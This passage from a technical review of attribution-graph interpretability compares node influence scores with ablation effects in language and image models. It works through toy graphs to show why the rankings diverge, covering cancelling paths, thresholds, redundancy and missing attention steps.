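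Backward planning also required the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines that the models had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered models complete both versions. If the words in the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the models should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. They produced it about equally often after both, so Hanna and Ameisen concluded that there was little backward planning.

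In the larger models, steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did. A looser criterion would have led to the opposite conclusion, because this change could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model was preparing for the new word.

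## How well do influence scores predict the effect of removing a feature?

To test how reliably influence scores rank features, researchers ablate many features one at a time and compare the effects with the scores. Experiments on hand-picked groups of features can confirm a particular explanation, but they don't show how reliable the ranking used to find those features is. In the one-at-a-time tests, the order of the scores roughly matches the order of the effects, with average rank correlations between about 0.55 and 0.72. The scores predict the size of any single effect much less accurately.

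### From a feature to the output

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on a sample of 20 prompts. For each feature, they measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the ablation. They compared this effect with the feature's influence, the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and its activation, all from the unmodified run.

Influence predicted the effects best, followed by direct edges and then activation. The researchers give only this order in their text and show the correlations in a chart. Activation is a weak baseline because it doesn't depend on what the feature writes or on which later features read it. Direct edges are a more useful comparison because both scores come from the same graph, so the gap between them shows how much the multi-step paths add.

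The researchers correlated the logarithms of the scores with the logarithms of the effects, which suits the way KL divergence behaves. For a small ablation effect that changes each logit $i$ by $\delta_i$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average change, weighted by these probabilities. Doubling a feature's effect on the logits therefore quadruples the KL divergence. On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line, so a score that is proportional to the effect on the logits can still reach a correlation of 1. A high correlation on these axes doesn't mean that a feature with twice the influence causes twice the KL divergence.

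The researchers ran the ablations with constrained patching and repeated them for different ranges of layers. The range must affect which score predicts best. If it extends to the last layer, a feature can change the logits only through its direct edges, so direct edge weights should predict the result at least as well as influence does. Any advantage of influence must come from shorter ranges, where the outputs of later MLPs can still change in response to the ablation.

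### From one feature to another

The influence matrix also contains a score for each pair of features. To test these scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. They expressed the change as a fraction of the later feature's original activation and ignored its sign because influence scores are unsigned.

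The average Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Scatter plots for three prompts show few pairs with a large influence and no effect, and few with a small influence and a large effect. One of the researchers' concerns was that inactive features might switch on and compensate for the ablated one. If this happened often, many pairs should have a large influence and little effect.

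Part of the agreement follows from the design of the experiment. The patching range covered the ablated feature's own layer and the next two, so only the direct edge can change the input of a target up to three layers later. As long as the target stays above its threshold, the relative change in its activation $a_t$ is

$$\frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{a_t} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|} \times \frac{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}{a_t}$$

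The first factor on the right is the source's share of the target's inputs, and the second is the same for all the target's sources. Suppose a target has an activation of 5 and inputs whose absolute values add up to 10. Sources that supply 2 and 1 have shares of 0.2 and 0.1, and removing each one alone changes the activation by 40% and 20%, respectively.

If the target is in the layer right after the source, no other feature can lie between them, so the source's share equals its influence. The experimental ranking of that target's sources must then match the graph's, except where normalisation or a threshold changes the order.

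At longer distances, the design tends to lower the correlation. For targets two or three layers later, influence includes paths through intermediate features, but the patching blocks those paths. For targets beyond that, the ablation omits whatever a cross-layer feature writes after the patching range. The figure of 0.72 could therefore overstate or understate how well influence predicts a feature's full effect. In a model with 17 MLP layers, like the 18-layer research model, a third of layer pairs are at most three layers apart. The researchers call their choice of patching range arbitrary.

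### Does the local replacement model respond like the original?

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how closely the local replacement model as a whole responds like the original. They froze the attention patterns in both models, made the same change at one token position, and compared the resulting changes at every later layer. They made three kinds of change:

- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream
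- adding a random direction to the residual stream
- changing an earlier feature

They consider the third kind closest to what occurs in the model's normal use. Random directions may have little effect on the model, while the local replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. With the largest dictionary, similarities at this distance ranged from around 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

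The two figures are related. If $c$ is the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one, then the squared error relative to the true change's squared length is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$, this error can't fall below 0.36, whatever the length of the predicted change. An error of 0.4 is close to that limit, so one layer later the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right, and most of the error comes from the direction of the predicted change. If the predicted change were twice as long as the true one, the error would be 1.8 at the same cosine similarity, which is more than the error of 1 from predicting no change at all.

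Over several layers, predictions of the size of changes lost far more accuracy than predictions of their direction. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominator fixed. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also increases the denominator, which scales down the input to later layers, and the replacement model leaves out this reduction.

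As dictionaries grew, the directions got slightly worse and the errors in magnitude got much worse, even though the replacement and completeness scores had improved. This can happen because training only rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP outputs on ordinary text, and a transcoder can get better at that without responding to an altered input as the MLP would.

Per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their error then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs' shorter paths may explain the difference.

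### How can the ranking hold up when the predictions don't?

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their successful experiments on individual prompts. The conflict is smaller than it seems because those experiments are a less strict test. In them, the researchers usually change a whole group of features, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use the range of layers with the largest effect.

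The correlation of 0.72 is also compatible with the decay, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the changes. For example, if ablating a feature changes four later features by 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the predicted changes are 20, 6, 5 and 0.5, the rank correlation is 1. But the normalised squared error is about 1.85, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

Influence scores also avoid the worst problem of the local replacement model, which is that its predicted changes grow from layer to layer. Each step of a path multiplies the path's strength by a share between 0 and 1, so the strength can't grow. A researcher who uses only the scores never relies on the predicted size of a change many layers later.

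The effects of different features also vary greatly, which makes them easier to rank. If the largest effects are a thousand times the smallest, a score can be wrong by a factor of three on most features and still rank them fairly well. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithms of the effects are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of ten. If influence correlates with them at 0.72, a typical prediction is still off by a factor of about five. A feature with ten times the influence of another is then likely to have the larger effect, but one with 1.5 times the influence is only slightly more likely than not to.

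Finally, the two tests disturb the model to different degrees. An ablation removes one active feature and holds the MLP outputs of the next layers fixed. The test of the local replacement model includes changes that the model would not normally encounter, and it lets inactive features become active in response. Both the unusual changes and the newly active features can cause further differences between the two models.

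### The pairwise test on diffusion models

*DifFRACT* tests pairs of features in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. The model has separate residual streams and MLPs for image patches and prompt tokens. Since an image has no logits, each graph explains the pre-activation of one chosen feature at one step. The test therefore covers influence between features but not on the finished image.

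The test used 86 graphs. In each, the researchers picked the 30 features with the most total influence on other features. They removed each one from the original model at a single position and measured how the pre-activations of the other 29 changed. This gave 870 ordered pairs per graph, but at most 435 of them were informative, because an earlier feature can affect a later one but not the reverse. The researchers discarded pairs in which both the predicted and the actual effect were practically zero. Keeping them would have raised the correlation, since the prediction matches the actual effect in all of these pairs.

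The test is harder than the one on language models in one respect, because everything after the altered MLP output runs as usual, including later MLPs and attention. Direct effects are therefore no longer almost certain to match the graph.

| Target of the graph | Graphs | Rank correlation: mean (range) | Linear correlation: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature | 51 | 0.68 (0.35–0.90) | 0.77 (0.61–0.91) |
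| Text feature | 35 | 0.55 (0.32–0.73) | 0.74 (0.37–0.93) |

*DifFRACT* describes the image result as comparable to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported. The similarity is encouraging, but the comparison is loose. Limiting the test to 30 influential features probably lowers the correlation, because it leaves out the many weak features that would be easy to rank below them.

The choice of units may also lower the agreement between influence scores and measured effects. Influence is a share of a target's inputs, while the measured effect is an absolute change in pre-activation. A 10% share is 5 units if a target's inputs add up to 50, but only 0.2 units if they add up to 2. The two measures can therefore rank pairs with different targets in different orders, even if the graph is accurate for both pairs. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each effect by the target's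 original activation.

In a graph with a rank correlation of 0.90, the scores can almost replace the ablations, while at 0.35 they give only a rough hint. A researcher can't tell which kind of graph they have without running at least some ablations. The 86 targets also come from the paper's own case studies, so they aren't a random sample of the model's features, although the researchers did not pick the pairs within each graph by hand.

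The rank correlation between influence scores and ablation effects is lower for text targets than for image targets, even though the text graphs are more complete. Features supply on average 84% of the quantity the graph explains for text targets, compared with 46% for image targets, where error nodes supply another 30%. Completeness here covers only the direct inputs to the target, while the ablation test covers pairs throughout the graph, so the two figures need not agree, and completeness can't substitute for the ablation test.

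Expanding the graph improved the predictions only a little. On 30 targets, *DifFRACT* compared graphs that trace the inputs of at most 500 features with graphs that trace up to 1,500. Raising this limit increased the rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.69 and roughly doubled the number of nodes left after pruning, from 317 to 652. Most of the disagreement must therefore have causes other than the limit.

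The researchers repeated the test with 80 graphs for each of two other image generators. The mean rank correlation was 0.62 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.58 for SD3.5-medium. During denoising, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in FLUX.1[dev] but fell from 0.68 to 0.50 in SD3.5-medium.

### What a rank correlation hides about the top features

Researchers mostly look at a few dozen nodes at the top of the ranking, but a rank correlation gives every feature the same weight. In a graph with 1,000 features, a score that reversed the order of the 20 most important ones but ranked the rest correctly would still have a rank correlation above 0.9999. A score that ranked those 20 correctly and the other 980 at random would have a correlation of only about 0.06, although it would be far more useful.

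A rank correlation of 0.72 therefore does not show how accurate the top of the ranking is. If the logarithms of influence and effect were both normally distributed with this correlation, only about 30% of the pairs in the top 1% by influence would also be in the top 1% by effect, though nearly all the others would have above-average effects.

Real scores may predict effects better than this for the pairs with the highest influence. In the test on FLUX.1[schnell], the linear correlations are higher than the rank correlations, especially for text. A linear correlation depends mostly on the few pairs with the largest values, so the gap suggests that influence is more accurate for those pairs than for the rest. Scatter plots of four graphs in *DifFRACT* are consistent with this. In the plots for text targets, the high-influence pairs lie close to a line, while pairs with the same low or moderate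 score can differ in effect by a factor of ten or more.

A high linear correlation can also come from just a few pairs. If one pair is far above all others in both influence and effect, the correlation is close to 1 even if the order of the next 30 is random. A more direct measure would be the share of the 20 features with the largest effects that are also among the 20 with the highest influence.

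A large difference in score does seem informative. In another experiment, *DifFRACT* studies a layer 12 feature that responds to reflections in water and mirrors. Its strongest source by far is a similar feature in layer 11. Suppressing that source removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two other layer 11 features, whose direct contributions were about 1% as large, left all 85 images unchanged. This case study compares extremes, and it uses direct contributions, not influence. It doesn't show whether the fifth feature in a ranking matters more than the fifteenth.

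### Replications and the models they cover

Hanna and colleagues repeated two of the Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they again found intermediate Texas features. They multiplied these features by −4 and added California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, at ten times their original values. The most likely next token changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which had a probability of 30%, while the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%.

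The other case study used a Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt. Normally the model continued in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers held the features for Spanish at −2 times their original values while the model wrote, it continued in English. They used a cross-layer transcoder for the first prompt and per-layer transcoders for the second, so the approach doesn't depend on one kind of dictionary.

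These results show that people outside the original project can find similar mechanisms in a public model, although two of the four researchers also worked on the original method. The experiments don't test whether influence scores rank features correctly, because the researchers chose the features by reading the graph and changed whole groups of them by large factors. Testing for a correlation would also require removing features with low scores to check that this has little effect. Most of the experiments on Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 by Hanna and Ameisen and by Mao and colleagues don't test the ranking either. At best, they compare selected features with random ones, which shows that the selected features matter more than average but not that a higher score means a larger effect.

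The correlations cover a narrower set of models. Those for language models come from Ameisen and colleagues (March 2025), who used cross-layer transcoders and 20 prompts in each of the two ablation tests. Their test of the local replacement model used the 18-layer research model, which was trained only to predict text. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only commercial language model among these, comes from case studies. The correlations for per-layer transcoders, the kind available for most open language models, come from the three image generators.

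## Why can the ranking by influence differ from the ranking by effect?

Influence scores and ablations disagree partly because the original model doesn't always respond as the replacement model predicts. But the two rankings can differ even if the graph contains every relevant node and every edge weight is correct. The five-node graph that illustrated the influence calculation shows why, and it is small enough that we can work out the effect of removing each node by hand.

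### Removing each node in turn

Suppose both features have a threshold of zero and no bias. F1 then has an activation of 5 (4 from T and 1 from E), and F2 has an activation of 2 (3 from F1 and −1 from E). The logit L receives 1 from F1, 2 from F2 and −1 from T, so its value is 2.

Without T, F1 keeps only the 1 unit from E. Its activation falls to a fifth of what it was, so F2 receives 0.6 from F1 instead of 3. With the −1 from E, F2's pre-activation is −0.4, and F2 switches off. L now receives only 0.2 from F1, so it has fallen by 1.8. The same steps for the other nodes give:

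| Node removed | F1 | F2 | L | Change in L | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 2 | 2 | | |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0.625 |
| F2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| E | 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 0.25 |

T has the highest influence but only the third-largest effect. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.4.

Turning influence into effect one step at a time shows where they part:

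| Node | Influence | Contribution to L, signs ignored | Contribution to L, signs kept | Change in L when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.75 | 4.2 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| F1 | 0.625 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| E | 0.25 | 1.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The two middle columns add up the contributions of a node's paths in logit units rather than shares. T contributes −1 directly, 0.8 through F1, and 2.4 through F1 and then F2. These add up to 4.2 when signs are ignored and 2.2 when they are included, so including them moves F1 above T. The last column also accounts for features switching off, which moves F2 above T. Using logit units instead of shares changes no ranks here, but it can in other graphs.

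### Paths that cancel

T supports the answer through F1 and works against it through its direct edge. Influence adds these two effects when it should subtract one from the other.

Contributions of opposite sign don't distort the ranking when they come from separate nodes. Suppose a logit receives +10 from one feature, −9.9 from a second and +2 from a third. The first two have influence scores of about 0.46 and 0.45. These high scores are reasonable even though the two contributions nearly cancel, because removing either feature alone changes the logit by about 10.

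If the features that contribute +10 and −9.9 to the logit get all their input from the same earlier feature, that earlier feature has an influence of 0.91. Removing it changes the logit by only 0.1, because both contributions disappear together. Removing the third feature changes the logit by 2, twenty times as much, although its influence is only 0.09.

Influence scores also discard the signs of a feature's effects when a graph explains several output tokens. If a model gives "a" and "an" a probability of 50% each, a feature that raises both logits by 1 can get the same influence as one that raises "an" by 1 and lowers "a" by 1. Raising both logits equally leaves the choice between "a" and "an" unchanged.

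Setting negative edge weights to zero, an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, partly corrects the ranking. F1 moves to first place and the rank correlation with the effects rises to 0.8, but T still ranks above F2.

Clamping also distorts the scores. E gets a positive score for the support it gives through F1, although it lowers the output overall. The earlier feature that feeds both +10 and −9.9 still scores 0.83, against 0.17 for the third feature. A node that acts only by suppressing others scores zero. In the Michael Jordan example, basketball features have negative edges to the "football" logit. Clamping would delete those edges from a graph of that logit, although removing the features might raise "football" considerably. Ameisen and colleagues say that attribution in general doesn't handle inhibition well.

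Keeping the signs until the end would give the order F1, T, F2, E in the example. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* gives a signed definition that seems to describe such a score, but for the calculation it refers to Ameisen and colleagues' procedure, which removes the signs first.

Removing the signs early helps prevent distorted scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies a similar calculation to graphs that link the sentences a model generates, not its features. When the calculation kept negative values, the signs flipped along the paths, and the sums for key sentences of the prompt became negative, which erased their influence. When it also skipped scaling each node's inputs to sum to 1, values grew so large that only one generated sentence seemed to matter. Something similar can happen in feature graphs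 at any feature whose inputs nearly cancel.

### Features that switch off

A feature with inputs of +10 and −9.9 has an activation of 0.1. If it contributes 1 unit to the logit, a signed calculation assigns +100 units to the first input and −99 to the second.

The first figure is far too large. The feature's activation can't fall below zero, so removing the +10 only switches the feature off, and the logit loses the 1 unit it was getting. The second figure is correct because increases have no such limit. Removing the −9.9 raises the activation from 0.1 to 10 and the contribution from 1 unit to 100. Influence gives the two inputs nearly equal scores, even though removing the −9.9 has 99 times the effect of removing the +10.

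In the five-node graph, T falls behind F2 because of the same floor. Removing T would lower L by 2.2 units if F2 could go negative, but F2 stops at zero, so L falls by only 1.8. For the same reason, removing F1 lowers L by 3 units instead of 4. Removing F2 lowers L by the full 2 units on its edge, because no other feature lies between it and the logit.

Thresholds can also make a weak input decisive. Suppose a feature receives 9 units from one source and 1 from another, and has a bias of −9. Its activation is 1, and removing either source switches it off. The two sources have equal effects, but their shares of the input are 0.9 and 0.1. If this feature were the only route to the output, pruning the weaker source would remove an input that the answer needs.

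How often this happens depends on how many features are only just active, which an attribution graph doesn't show. The threshold error also grows with the size of the change. In the example, halving T's contribution leaves F2 active and lowers L by 1.1, half of the signed 2.2, so T would have ranked above F2 under a smaller intervention. The ranking by effect therefore depends partly on using full removal as the test.

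### Shares instead of amounts

A source that supplies all of a feature's visible inputs gets full credit for that feature, which overstates the source's effect when a bias supplies most of the activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10, with 8 units from its bias and 2 from a single source, and the feature supplies 5 of the 10 units that reach the logit. The source has an influence of 0.5, but removing it lowers the feature's activation only from 10 to 8 and the logit by 1. Another feature that contributes 3 units directly to the logit has an influence of only 0.3, but removing it lowers the logit by 3.

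Cancellation produces the opposite error. F2 has 4 units of unsigned input but an activation of only 2, so each unit of input accounts for twice as much of its activation as the shares imply. The path T→F1→F2→L has a strength of 0.3, which is 1.2 of L's 4 units of unsigned input, but it contributes 2.4.

For a path $s \to f_1 \to \cdots \to f_k \to L$ with strength $P$, the correction is

$$\text{contribution without sign} = P\,G_L \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{G_{f_i}}{a_{f_i}}$$

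where $G$ is a node's total unsigned input and $a$ its activation. The ratio $G/a$ is above 1 if inputs cancel strongly and below 1 if a positive bias supplies much of the activation. Because the ratios multiply, a path through four features with a ratio of 2 each is sixteen times as strong as its score suggests. Long paths can thus be much too weak or much too strong in the calculation, while a direct edge to the logit needs no correction of this kind.

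### Credit collects upstream

A node near the input can lie on many paths to the output, and its influence score adds up the contributions from all of them. In the example, T gets 80% of F1's influence in addition to the influence from its direct edge. This ranks T first, even though F1 is the only node on which it has the largest effect.

The tokens and error nodes always have a total influence of 1, because every backward walk in a complete graph ends at one of them. The features' total influence is the mean path length minus 1. In the cross-layer "telephone" graph, which has a replacement score of 0.61 and a mean path length of about 2, that total is about 1. If the prompt has six tokens and a hundred active features at each, the average token scores about 0.1 and the average feature about 0.0016, so tokens rank high almost automatically.

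This matters less for the published correlations, because Ameisen and colleagues ablated features, not tokens. With T and E left out, influence ranks the remaining nodes in the five-node graph correctly. However, early features accumulate influence in the same way as tokens.

If all weights are positive and there are no biases, the credit an early node gets through later nodes is accurate, because removing it takes away everything that depends on it. The credit is too high when later features depend on the early node less than their visible inputs suggest. For example, in a chain of five features, each feature after the first might get half its activation from its bias and half from the feature before it. All five have the same influence, because no other node feeds the last four. But removing the first lowers the second by a half, the third by a quarter and the fifth by a sixteenth, so the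 first has only a sixteenth of the last one's effect.

### Why do most single features seem to do nothing?

The errors so far would remain even if ablation measured importance perfectly, but ablation has its own problems when several features do the same job. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, changed CLT features one at a time in two open models, with one forward pass for each change. One task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For example, after a prompt that describes Arthur and Ruby arguing and ends with "Ruby said to", the answer is "Arthur".

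Most of these changes had no measurable effect:

| Model | Active features per prompt | With a non-zero effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,190 | 185 | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4,188 | 255 | 6.1% |

The counts are averages, and a feature is counted once for each position where it is active. Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy and compensation among the features.

Some measured effects may be zero for more ordinary reasons. Activation patching normally replaces a feature's activation with its value on an altered prompt, and if the two values are equal, the swap changes nothing. Many features are also irrelevant to the task, and very small effects can disappear in rounding.

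Another of their results shows that this can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma on the same task, they kept the 200 features with the largest individual effects, which on an average prompt includes every feature with any effect. The resulting model's predictions were still far from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.76. When they instead kept 800 features chosen by a gradient-based score, the divergence fell to 0.15, even though most of those features had no effect on their own. Swaps between equal values don't explain these zero effects either, because the gradient-based score is zero for features whose activation is the same on both prompts.

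Chen and colleagues did not compare these effects with node influence, so the counts don't show how often influence is wrong. They do show that the two rankings are hard to compare, because nearly every active feature has some path to the output and therefore a positive influence, while over nine-tenths of the features would all tie in a ranking by single effects. Ameisen and colleagues correlated the logarithms of the effects, and zero has no logarithm, so either their ablations produced few zeros or they must have handled the zeros specially.

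One pair of features in Llama illustrates the overlap. A layer-0 feature responds to tokens that start with J, and another in the same layer responds to "Jacob". To measure how two features $f$ and $g$ interact, Chen and colleagues use

$$\text{Syn}(f, g) = M(\{f, g\}) - M(\{f\}) - M(\{g\})$$

where $M$ is how much of the model's performance a set of features recovers. If each recovers 0.5 alone and both recover 0.6 together, the result is −0.4, which means that they mostly supply the same thing. For the J feature and the Jacob feature it was −0.375, the most negative value among the J feature's partners. The researchers suggest that the Jacob feature could be a redundant copy that arose in training the transcoder, or a shortcut that suppresses the J feature's contribution on this name.

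The two rankings differ when a feature has a large influence but the rest of the model compensates for its removal. Redundancy doesn't always cause this. If seven features each add a seventh of a signal, each has a small influence and a small effect, so the rankings agree.

### Backups and counterweights

Researchers knew of such compensation before attribution graphs existed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model during factual recall caused another attention layer to contribute more. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backup mechanisms to form. Dropout had been proposed as an explanation for the compensation, but this result shows that it isn't necessary.

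In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that much of what looks like repair is a *counterweight*, a component that opposes another one even before any ablation. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of their interventions and fitted the response of each downstream unit $r$ with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $own_r$ is a fixed part and $\gamma_r$ is a gain that exists in the unmodified model. An ordinary ablation gives only one uncalibrated point on the line. The line fitted 68 of 81 downstream directions in four models from different families, on a task of judging factual claims.

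Suppose a component adds 5 to a logit and also drives a second component that subtracts 3. Removing the first component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 2, as if something had repaired 60% of the damage. If the two components were features in an attribution graph, the repair would be visible from the start as a negative path. Influence ignores signs, so it would be 8 instead of 2, and in such cases the error from redundancy is the same as the error from ignoring signs.

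True backups, by contrast, become important only after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task, and their units were neurons and directions inside the model. We therefore don't yet know how much of the compensation among transcoder features comes from counterweights.

### When ablation is the misleading measure

A counterweight makes the influence score too high, but redundancy can also make the ablation effect too low. In a small graph, sources A and B each supply 1 unit to both feature P and feature Q. P adds the total, 2, to the output. Q has a bias of −1, so it subtracts only the amount by which the total exceeds 1. The output is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing either source lowers P to 1 and Q to 0, so the output is still 1.

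Removing A lowers P to 1 and Q to 0 but leaves the output at 1, and removing B does the same. Removing both lowers the output to 0. A researcher who ablated one source at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant, although the whole answer depends on them. A signed calculation also gives each source zero, because its paths through P and Q cancel. Influence gives each source 0.5, which is the most informative of the three results in this case.

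*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this *overdetermination*, where several causes are each sufficient for the effect, and distinguishes it from *preemption*, where an active cause also prevents a second one from mattering. Ablating the first cause reveals the second in preemption, but no single ablation reveals overdetermination, so a researcher has to test sets of components. Chen and colleagues' average Gemma prompt has 5,190 active features, which form over 13 million pairs alone.

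Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) decided against ablating sparse autoencoder features for these reasons in *Many Are My Names*, their study of how a Gemma model represents the speaker of a text. They add that the model can recover lost information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

The researchers steered features instead, by adding or subtracting twice a feature's peak activation, but this method can overstate a feature's role. As a control, they steered with 50 random directions in each of three layers. Between 40% and 72% of these produced an effect consistent enough to pass the test used for real features. Most of these effects fitted none of the categories found for real features, but a visible effect at that strength still doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

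Ablation's bias matters less for a ranking when the features differ greatly in importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if compensation hides a large fraction of their effect. It also found that compensation was generally incomplete, though sometimes complete or even excessive. Borderline components, such as features near a pruning threshold, are the most likely to be misclassified.

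Ameisen and colleagues also consider necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion", because mechanisms that work in parallel may be worth finding even if the model can do without any one of them. But researchers can't explain every failed prediction this way. If they assumed an unseen backup whenever ablating a high-influence feature had no effect, no ablation could be evidence against the score.

When a feature has high influence but no effect, a researcher can look for the reason by first adding up its signed paths. A sum near zero suggests cancellation, though the example with A and B shows that it doesn't rule out redundancy. The researcher can then remove the feature together with others that have similar edges. If removing the group has a much larger effect than the sum of the members' separate effects, single ablations understated their role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups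 in a related way, by removing the main circuit and then looking for previously weak components that have become important. If the feature still has no effect in any of these tests, and removing equally large groups of low-influence features has as much effect as removing its group, its high score is probably a mistake.

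## What if the decisive step is not in the graph?

Node influence ranks only the nodes in an attribution graph, so a missing step gets no score. The graph can lack the reason the model attended to a particular token, the content of error nodes, the effect of features that stayed off, or an intermediate step that the transcoder skips. Error nodes usually show up as a low replacement score. In the other cases the replacement score can stay high, and skipping a step can even raise it.

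### Why did the model attend to that token?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph Ameisen and colleagues built, features for "Sally" at the first mention have direct edges to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote the name. The graph therefore shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the prompt, which a reader could guess without the graph.

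The graph doesn't show how the model, having reached a second "Aunt", found the "Sally" that followed the first one. Small models do this with *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. The graph treats the attention patterns from the original run as constants, so it has no node or edge for this matching step. Older methods could find the step in two-layer models, and the researchers concede that their method might count as a regression on this prompt.

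The omission matters more when nobody can guess the mechanism. Another prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". That explanation doesn't depend on history, so a question about American independence could produce the same graph with "a" in place of "b". The researchers later found three features that seem to fire on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

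A feature that affects the output only by directing attention has an influence of zero, even if the answer depends on it heavily, so pruning removes it early. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly through attention patterns.

Neither the replacement score nor the completeness score shows that the decisive step is missing. In the Aunt Sally graph, a backward walk can go from the logit through the "Sally" features to the token "Sally", and this path counts as a complete explanation in the replacement score. A researcher has to notice that the graph has a strong edge from an earlier position but nothing that distinguishes that position from the other candidates. It also helps to run an intervention both with and without frozen attention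 patterns. A large difference between the results means that part of the effect runs through attention, as it did in Hanna and Ameisen's rhyming experiments.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to trace attention patterns back to features. An attention head gives each available position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query side) and $x_k$ the stream at a position that might supply it (the key side). Apart from a constant scale, the score is

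$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. Both streams are sums of feature vectors, a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i a_j \,(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

where $i$ runs over the features active on the query side and $j$ over those on the key side. Each term is a *QK attribution*, the contribution of one pair to the score, and together the terms add up to the score exactly.

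Suppose a head has to choose between the three options of a multiple-choice question. A "multiple-choice answer needed" feature has an activation of 2 on the query side, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on the key side, at option B. If the product of the two feature directions through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. The query-side bias paired with the same "correct answer" feature might add 1.2 and everything else 0.3, for a total of 4.5. The other two options have no "correct answer" feature and score 0.3 each. Softmax then gives option B about 97% of the attention among the three.

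A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. This is hard to compute in a transcoder graph, because a single edge can combine so many chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through only one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$, which they call its *head loading*, is

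$$a_s a_t\,(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s)\,\alpha_h$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

The drawback of this change is that autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so attributions through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. As alternatives, the researchers tried autoencoders on the attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for the attention layers. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

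### What QK attributions recovered

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method recovered both halves of the induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", some heads attend from first names to the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and carry over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

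To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads for this. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

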